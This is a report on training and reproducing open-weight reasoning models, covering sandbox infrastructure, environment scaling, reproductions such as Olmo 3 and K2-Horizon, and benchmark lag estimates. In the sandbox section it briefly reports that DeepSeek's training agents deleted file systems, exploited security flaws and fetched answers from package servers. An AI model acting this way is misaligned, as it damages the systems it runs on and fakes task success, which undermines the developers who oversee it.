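DeepSeek says it used no new post-training algorithms for V4.1-Flash and credits better data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from post-training. It doesn't publish an experiment that isolates their effect. Before any post-training, V4.1-Flash already scored 79.4% on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 69.5% for V4-Flash, so environments can't explain the whole improvement between the two releases.

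Controlled experiments support the general point that training in more environments improves results. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to almost 2,000, and the average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came from the first 500 environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the number of attempts fixed and spread them over 8 to 256 environments. Results improved faster with more environments than with more tasks or more attempts per task, even though the model practised far less often in each environment. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), which trained 849 models at Apple, similarly found that new tools and databases help more than new tasks as the data budget grows.

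Developers trying to copy reasoning training may not need thousands of environments to begin. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results on one tool-use test with 85 environments and 2,575 tasks than other teams got with much larger collections. It also reports diminishing returns, because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75, but we'd expect a smaller gain from adding 10 environments than from adding 25. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how many environments a frontier model could use.

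### Sandboxes and million-token runs

An agent in training runs commands that nobody has checked, so each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated environment that the developer can discard afterwards. If DeepSeek made 16 attempts at each of 512 coding tasks, as it did with R1's questions, one round would require 8,192 sandboxes, each with the right software installed. Each sandbox has to stay open for its whole attempt, because later commands depend on the files and programs left by earlier ones.

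*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system DeepSeek built to run sandboxes. One unit has about 160 servers, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory in total. It handles about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. DeepSeek uses several of these units and reports that demand grew to millions of simultaneous sandboxes during V4.1 training.

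That is about 13 sandboxes per core, which is possible because an agent's sandbox sits idle while the model writes its next command. Memory is harder to share because an idle sandbox's files and running programs stay in it. If every sandbox used the 4 gigabytes requested in DeepSeek's sample code, 380,000 of them would need about six times the memory the unit has. DSec therefore shares identical data between sandboxes and takes back memory they aren't using. These servers use ordinary processors, so this part of the work depends less on the scarce chips that the United States restricts.

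Agents also damage their sandboxes. DeepSeek's agents have deleted entire file systems and exploited newly disclosed security flaws, and some have retrieved answers from servers that supply software packages. Anyone copying this training has to guard against such behavior too, or the model may learn to break its environment instead of doing the task.

DeepSeek trains on sequences of up to a million tokens, more than 30 times R1-Zero's original limit, and other jobs or hardware failures can interrupt such long attempts before they end. Restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning would bias the training. If the chance of an interruption were 10% each hour, a one-hour attempt would finish 90% of the time and a ten-hour attempt only 35% of the time, so the model would see too many short attempts and learn to be brief. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company avoids this by saving every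 token as the model writes it, so that the attempt can continue where it stopped. DSec also records each command and its result, so a resumed job doesn't have to run the same command twice.

V4.1-Flash's results on the hardest coding tasks kept improving as the token limit rose to a million. A team with shorter runs might match it on everyday coding but still fall behind on work that takes many hours.

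### What others can reuse

Moonshot has released more of this infrastructure than most developers have. AgentENV, the software that ran Kimi K3's training sandboxes, is public under the MIT licence, according to the magazine Open Source For You. The blogger codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's training used 51 million sandboxes, which would take one DSec unit about 17 days at its normal rate. Moonshot also published code that speeds up K3's attention mechanism and helps spread the model across many chips.

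Smaller developers can also use general-purpose tools instead of building a platform from scratch. *InfiX-V1* (2026) combined two existing systems, Harbor to organize the tasks and E2B to run the sandboxes, and created more than 100,000 sandboxes during training and testing, a small fraction of K3's number.

The environments are harder to obtain. DeepSeek explains how it makes them, and another team could follow the description with its own agents, but would still have to pay to generate, test and repair the tasks. *WEFT* (2026) warns against simply counting environments. It treats training on tool use as a systems problem in which stable sampling and reliable infrastructure matter as much as the number of environments.

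### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Chinese developers generally have much less compute than the leading American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can keep up by inventing better methods, replicating other developers' methods, or using the outputs of stronger models. Each could make training cheaper, but the gap narrows only if the developer with less compute benefits more than the one with more.

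Ho doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. Scarcity pushes companies like DeepSeek to find efficient methods such as GRPO, but testing new ideas takes compute. Some inventions, including the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Richer companies can hire more of the best researchers, too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

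Replication is often quick. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. But a laboratory that learns a method on release day still has to complete its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can also copy its rival, which is especially easy when the rival publishes everything.

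Ho finds the case for distillation strongest, because it helps the poorer developer more and needs fairly little data. The models distilled from R1 were trained on about 4 billion tokens, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. For example, if it made a developer's compute three times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Ho expects poorer developers to need their own environments and reinforcement learning even if they distill, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have since invested heavily in both.

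### Releases since Ho's essay

Moonshot conceded in July that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. DeepSeek made a stronger claim for V4.1-Flash in September, saying it could match closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks". DeepSeek's own results, all percentages, are more mixed:

| Test | V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
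| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 67.5 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 90.6 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 43.3 | 34.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 12.6 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8 | 43.5 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

V4.1-Flash is level with the closed models on the first two tests. Its narrow leads there mean little, because its DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% depending on the software connecting it to its tools. All four models score around 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that test now barely distinguishes them. On the two harder versions, V4.1-Flash is well behind Opus 5. The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month.

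*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an open model with 375 billion parameters. The model beats one version of GPT-5.6 on a tool-use test, but expert-level science remains its main weakness. This fits the earlier finding that distillation and reinforcement learning improve reasoning more readily than they add knowledge. Tools can make up for some of the missing knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9% and Opus 5 scored 63.6%.

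The results are therefore consistent with Ho's conclusion that the gap has narrowed but not closed, but they don't show that distillation narrowed it. Moonshot says changes to K3's architecture and training made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, which would count as invention. DeepSeek credits its training environments. Both companies have also been accused of distillation, and outsiders can't measure how much each of these factors contributed.

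It is also unclear whether DeepSeek did this with a tenth of the compute. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For V4.1-Flash, with 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for R1. DeepSeek had evidently learned to get much more from the same amount of pretraining. But the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the agents that built and tested the environments, the 40 or more teacher models used in the final distillation, and all the experiments. DeepSeek hasn't published the compute for any of these.

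## Reproductions that publish data and code

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish the questions, example traces and environments that outsiders would need to rerun their training. A few projects publish most of this kind of material. Other teams have repeated training on checked answers, usually on a small scale. But the strongest models with public training data learned much of their reasoning from text generated by Chinese open-weight models.

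### The first attempts, in early 2025

Four projects tried to repeat parts of DeepSeek's work in public within months of R1's release. The smallest was TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on narrow tasks such as Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 53 from 4, 7 and 25 (4 × 7 + 25). A 3-billion-parameter model learned to try combinations, check them and start again, for less than $30 of computing, while a 0.5-billion-parameter model only guessed. The team reproduced the change in behaviour that DeepSeek had described, but did not test whether it carried over to other tasks.

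In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain PPO, scoring each answer as right or wrong, then published their questions, code and weights. Their model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model scored 47.0% after about ten times as many steps. The difference is a third of one problem, so the results are effectively the same. Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduces that DeepSeek run well, but it does not reproduce R1-Zero, which started from a base model about 20 times as large.

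In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models, including Llama and Mistral models, on about 8,000 questions from two public mathematics collections. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. A gain on a non-Qwen model is useful evidence because even random rewards can raise scores on some Qwen models. However, some of the training questions came from the same collection as the test, and none of the ten models came close to R1 on competition problems. They also found that longer answers did not always contain more checking.

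Hugging Face's Open-R1 had the broadest plan, which was to rebuild R1's distilled models, then reproduce R1-Zero, and finally reproduce the whole pipeline. It achieved the first aim with 350,000 reasoning traces generated by R1. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on them scored 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model in Hugging Face's tests. The project released code for reinforcement learning but did not release a full-scale reproduction of R1-Zero or R1.

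### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think

Most of these projects started from Qwen models, whose training data is secret. Ai2 avoided this problem by training its own base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and publishing the data. *Olmo 3* describes pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then mid-training it on text that deliberately included reasoning traces. Ai2 then trained it in three further stages to produce Olmo 3 Think, released in November 2025.

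Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on about 2.25 million examples, with many of the questions taken from OpenThoughts. Most of the traces for mathematics, code and precise instructions came from QwQ-32B, and those for conversation and safety came from R1. This stage probably improved the model more than any other. The base model scored 43.8% on the MATH problems and the fine-tuned model scored 95.6%, although Ai2 tested the two in different ways.

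More imitation then stopped helping. When Ai2 fine-tuned a 7B development version on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3% to 64.5%. Ai2 suspects that these answers were worse than the examples the model had already seen. It found a better use for them in the second stage, preference training. For each of 200,000 prompts, it paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with a much weaker one from Qwen3 0.6B, and trained the model to favour the better answer. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

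$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid q)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_r\mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ is the worse one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 5 and lowers that of the worse one by 5. The bracket is then 10, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends on the contrast between the answers, so the better answer doesn't have to be one worth copying. With this method the development version's average rose to 72.9%.

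The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, using GRPO with several fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, code and instruction following, while Qwen3 32B graded conversational responses. Ai2 stopped after 750 steps for the first release, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The table gives the 32B model's score after each stage.

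| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0% | 34.4% | 47.6% | 68.1% | 37.3% |
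| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7% | 57.6% | 58.1% | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% | 75.6% |

Preference training raised programming scores more than all the reinforcement learning that followed. In mathematics, most of the gain from reinforcement learning came after the first release, and Ai2 stopped training only because it ran out of compute. Instruction following improved most, but Ai2 had trained the model on prompts with similar constraints, so the model's lead over Qwen 3 there is weak evidence of general ability. The chat score later lost all its gain from preference training. Science scores hardly moved, given that repeated GPQA tests of one model typically vary by about 1.5 points.

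The final model therefore performs about as well as Qwen 3 32B in competition mathematics but clearly worse in programming, puzzles and science. It scored higher than DeepSeek's 32B distilled model on most of the tests, including 78.1% to 56.3% on the 2025 AIME. The comparison limited every model to 32,768 tokens, which may have lowered some of the scores.

Ai2 also tested whether it needed all three stages. With the 7B model, fine-tuning alone gave an average of 70.1%. Adding reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9%, preference training alone to 72.7%, and both to 74.1%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the model learns partly different things from the two later stages.

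### What it would take to repeat Olmo 3

The first 32B release took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, and Ai2 puts the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took only nine of those days. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 used 224 chips for 21 more days. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, that cost about $226,000, slightly more than DeepSeek's figure for R1-Zero. An outsider could save most of the money by starting from one of Ai2's intermediate versions.

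Some evidence suggests that the recipe is repeatable. Ai2 ran the 7B model's reinforcement learning a second time with faster software and got similar performance in 6 days instead of 15. Its fine-tuned 7B model also scored 69.6% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 67.7% that Ai2 measured for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker3 was trained on much of the same mathematics data but started from a Qwen model.

### Reinforcement learning from a base model with public data

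Ai2 also repeated the R1-Zero experiment with its 7B base model. It used 13,300 mathematics questions, some from Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, and removed any that overlapped with the base model's training data or the tests. Pass@32 rose, and accuracy on AIME rose quickly and then more slowly, ending close to DAPO's results with a much larger Qwen model.

As a control, Ai2 repeated the run with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell, whereas random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the gains in the original run. The experiment is therefore better evidence for DeepSeek's method than experiments on Qwen models.

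But the base model's mid-training had already included reasoning traces. When Ai2 tried an early base model trained on too little reasoning data, its answers didn't get longer during reinforcement learning, and it didn't learn to backtrack or check its work. The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning with checked answers can improve a base model already trained on reasoning traces, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning would appear without that earlier training.

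### K2-Horizon's specialists

K2-Horizon, a family of six models released in November 2026 by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is much larger. Its biggest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. The team calls the models fully open and publishes the weights, 380 intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data and the code. For mid-training and post-training, however, it publishes only the programs that produced the data. Rerunning them will produce different text, so K2-Horizon's reasoning training is less reproducible than Olmo 3's.

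The largest model's post-training partly resembles DeepSeek-V4's. The team used a form of GRPO to train five specialist models, one each for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following (which included learning to admit ignorance). It then combined their parameters directly, which took a few minutes, whereas DeepSeek used distillation.

*K2-Horizon* describes two rules for merging the specialists. For the matrices that process every token, the merge keeps how strongly the base model's matrix stretches its input and combines the specialists' changes to the directions. For every other parameter, it averages only the changes made by specialists that altered that parameter. If one specialist raises a parameter by 0.005 and the other four leave it alone, a plain average would raise it by 0.001, while this rule raises it by the full 0.005.

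| Test | Before RL | Specialist | Merged | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 72.8% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 34.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9% | 20.5% | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 37.8% | None trained | 46.1% | 70.2% |

The merged model lost part of the customer service gain but beat the search specialist at search. It also improved at command-line work, for which there was no specialist. DeepSeek had reported that merging parameters damages a model, but this result is the best evidence so far that a careful merge can work at a very large scale. The team didn't compare merging with on-policy distillation on the same specialists, so it is still unknown which method is better.

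The office-work specialist adds to the evidence on whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Its pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and its pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, but the model also solved some tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. These were training tasks, so it might do less well on new ones.

The results in the last column of the table depend on other developers' models. After merging, the team fine-tuned the model on 330 billion tokens, with tasks and solutions generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This fine-tuning took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for the reinforcement learning. On three of the four tests, the fine-tuning added more points than the specialists and the merge combined. Part of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from the model learning the test software's response format and learning to wait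 when the terminal was slow, which it had never seen examples of.

K2-Horizon's 32B and 36B models learned to reason from mid-training and fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning of their own. The 32B model scored 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, far above Olmo 3.1 Think's score a year earlier, though the K2-Horizon model had a larger token budget and much newer teachers. It trailed Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 90.5%.

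The traces also carried traits of the models that wrote them. In one snapshot of the synthetic data, 9.2% of examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that nobody had given. Many of the models used to generate data called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and the team filtered out such examples. This makes the origin of the reasoning hard to trace, even in a project that documents its data this carefully. It doesn't prove that the models' developers trained on output from Claude or ChatGPT, since the web is full of text from both.

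### Nemotron as a source of data

As Lambert notes, NVIDIA withholds some of the data behind its Nemotron models, so an outsider can study a large part of the recipe but can't repeat the whole run. In the K2-Horizon team's tests, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 86.7% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as K2-Horizon's 87.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it scored 53.9%, well behind K2-Horizon's 70.2%.

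Nemotron's data may matter more to other developers than its models do. The K2-Horizon team converted 30 public post-training datasets into its own format. Of these, 18 were Nemotron datasets, which supplied about 15.5 million (93%) of the 16.6 million examples that passed the team's format checks. Ai2 also used Nemotron programming questions for Olmo 3.

Nemotron data also includes reasoning from other developers' models. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained that year's largest Nemotron reasoning model on R1's traces before applying reinforcement learning. A team that trains on public Nemotron data may therefore be learning indirectly from R1, a Chinese model.

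### OPEN-1B and the cost of an exact audit

The company Gensyn released OPEN-1B in September 2026. It is the only model here whose pretraining outsiders can check exactly, one step at a time. A single chip as fast as Gensyn's would take more than three and a half years to replay all 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

This exactness made training about five times slower than it would have been with standard software on the same 48 chips. Gensyn therefore used only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4% on a set of general tests, compared with 31.9% for OLMo 2 1B. Gensyn also describes its library of reproducible operations as proprietary, and an auditor who relies on it is using software from the company under audit.

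If the audit were extended to reasoning training, random sampling would be manageable, because Gensyn already computes each random number from a fixed seed and a position, so every machine draws the same ones. The timing of model updates would be a new and harder problem. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon were both updated while they were still writing answers, so different parts of one answer could come from different versions of the model, depending on how fast each machine ran. A developer would have to record which version wrote each token or give up these mid-answer updates, which more than doubled generation speed in Ai2's tests.

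### How independent the reproductions are

The table compares the projects by what they publish and whose reasoning they trained on. The scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the projects.

| Project | Size | Published | Source of reasoning traces | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | 7B | Weights, traces, code | R1 | AIME 2024: 52.7% |
| TinyZero | 0.5B to 7B | Tasks, code | None added | Countdown only |
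| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Up to 32B | Weights, questions, code | None added | AIME 2024: 48.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.5B to 32B | Weights, questions, code | None added | GSM8K: 79.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | Everything, including base model data | Some in mid-training | AIME: close to DAPO |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32B | Everything, including base model data | QwQ-32B, R1, Qwen3 | AIME 2024: 80.6% |
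| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | Weights, much of the data | R1 for a 2025 predecessor | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 53.9% |
| K2-Horizon | 375B | Weights, pretraining data, code | Mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 70.2% |
| OPEN-1B | 1.6B | All pretraining data, code, audit tool | No reasoning training | General tests: 25.4% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo independently reproduce the reinforcement learning step. Neither used traces from another reasoning model, but nobody outside the companies that made their base models knows how much written reasoning was in those models' training data. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is easier to check because its base model's training data is public.

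Anyone can download Olmo 3 Think's traces and repeat its training, but the traces came from QwQ-32B and R1, whose training data is secret. The K2-Horizon team ran its own large-scale reinforcement learning, but the model's released scores are due in large part to DeepSeek and Moonshot. If Chinese developers stopped releasing strong models, both teams would keep their methods but lose their source of better training examples.

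A fully independent reproduction would have to create its own teacher, as DeepSeek says it did with R1-Zero, and use only that teacher's traces to train a general model. None of these projects has done so. Starting from a base model that was not trained on other models' reasoning might be impossible, because ordinary web pages now contain so much of it.

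## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model by Raschka's measure. Other measurements from 2026 put the lag of leading open-weight models at two to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because they use different tests, but also because they measure the lag from different start and end points.

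### Computing a lag

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. An open-weight model's lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No other open-weight model did better over the following weeks, so the lag grew by a day every day and reached 93 days by 3 December. The average over those 30 days is 78.5 days, so averaging over time gives a longer lag than measuring on release day, even with the same models and tests.

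The lag also depends on the end date used. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 24 October. The lag is 53 days if counted to that day.

By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The count for R1 starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the early version of o1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

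These figures all describe past gaps. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368 points, and nobody can know how long open-weight developers will take to reach that score until one of them does. An open-weight model can also trail the best closed model while beating other closed models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index.

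### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. Its next estimate, from May 2026, was four months and 8 points for the first five months of that year. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives a range of 7 to 11 points for the newer gap, and the two estimates cover periods of very different length, so they are only weak evidence that the gap has grown.

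Epoch AI's matching rule is more lenient than Raschka's. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and the open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6's estimated range is 148.4 to 159.3, so it probably counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro despite its lower score. If Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

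Epoch AI also starts counting the lag later than Raschka does. Its stated rule is to count from the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight one. Suppose a closed model scores 100 in January, a much better closed model appears in April, and an open-weight model scores 100 in July. The lag is six months by Raschka's method and three months by Epoch AI's.

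The gap between Chinese and American models is longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is partly because some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, including Meta's Llama models, were American, so they shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

### Public and private tests

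Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they use different tests. A 2026 comparison used nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and eight private ones. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both, it was shortest around R1's release and had grown since.

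The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. They can do this without leaked answers, which can also raise a base model's score. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can build training environments that closely resemble a test's tasks. The model then improves more at those tasks than at similar work outside the test.

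But private tests differ from public ones in three other ways, each of which could make the lag on private tests look too long. In the 17-benchmark comparison, all three tests classed as reasoning were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of privacy. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some private tests were also not fully private, because closed developers had seen some of the material or received the questions through their own services.

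Kimi K3 shows that a model can do well on tests and still be judged weaker overall. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These counts don't contradict Moonshot, because they ignore the size of each win. Cloutier and colleagues say K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

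### CAISI's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs open-weight models on its own servers, which avoids faulty outside hosting. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, but on the tests in DeepSeek's own report it looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

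A poor set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA Diamond. The gap depends heavily on the task, as these scores from CAISI's evaluations of V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show:

| Test | Access | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
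| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | Not reported | 79% |

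Both open-weight models score close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where checked answers are easiest to get. But all three scores are nearly perfect, so the test could not show a large gap. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results fit the idea that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. The hacking puzzles fit it less well, because they are public and the gap is just as wide, though V4 Pro's score there is an estimate from part of the test. Open-weight models may simply be further behind at hacking than at mathematics.

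To turn such scores into a lag, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

where σ is the same function as in Ai2's preference training. The method can compare models that attempted different tasks, because solving half of a hard set indicates a higher ability than solving half of an easy one. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, and the difference of 460 points means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

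The estimated lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave equal weight to five subject areas, but of the nine tests it reported for V4 Pro, three were in mathematics and only one each in hacking and abstract reasoning. Those two tests showed some of the widest gaps, and each counted for more than any single mathematics test. Weighting every test equally would probably have given a shorter lag.

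GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5% to 10% lower.

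*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a method like Raschka's to an index from Artificial Analysis. It puts V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, the shortest lag in its records, and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI puts V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. The two methods therefore give opposite answers about which model was closer to the frontier at its release.

### Hacking and long tasks

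In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. The estimate is a range because the gap was larger on longer tasks. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash showed a similar pattern on command-line tasks.

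That month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models in early hacking tests. In October, *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, though that test has only 60 photos covering three pieces of furniture.

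K3.1 Pro has since surpassed earlier open-weight models. On 8 December, UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. The comparison implies that open-weight models trail by about five months, measured to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, and UK AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

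According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A lag in hacking can therefore partly reflect a developer's choice, and may not show what the developer's training methods could achieve.

### Does catch-up time halve?

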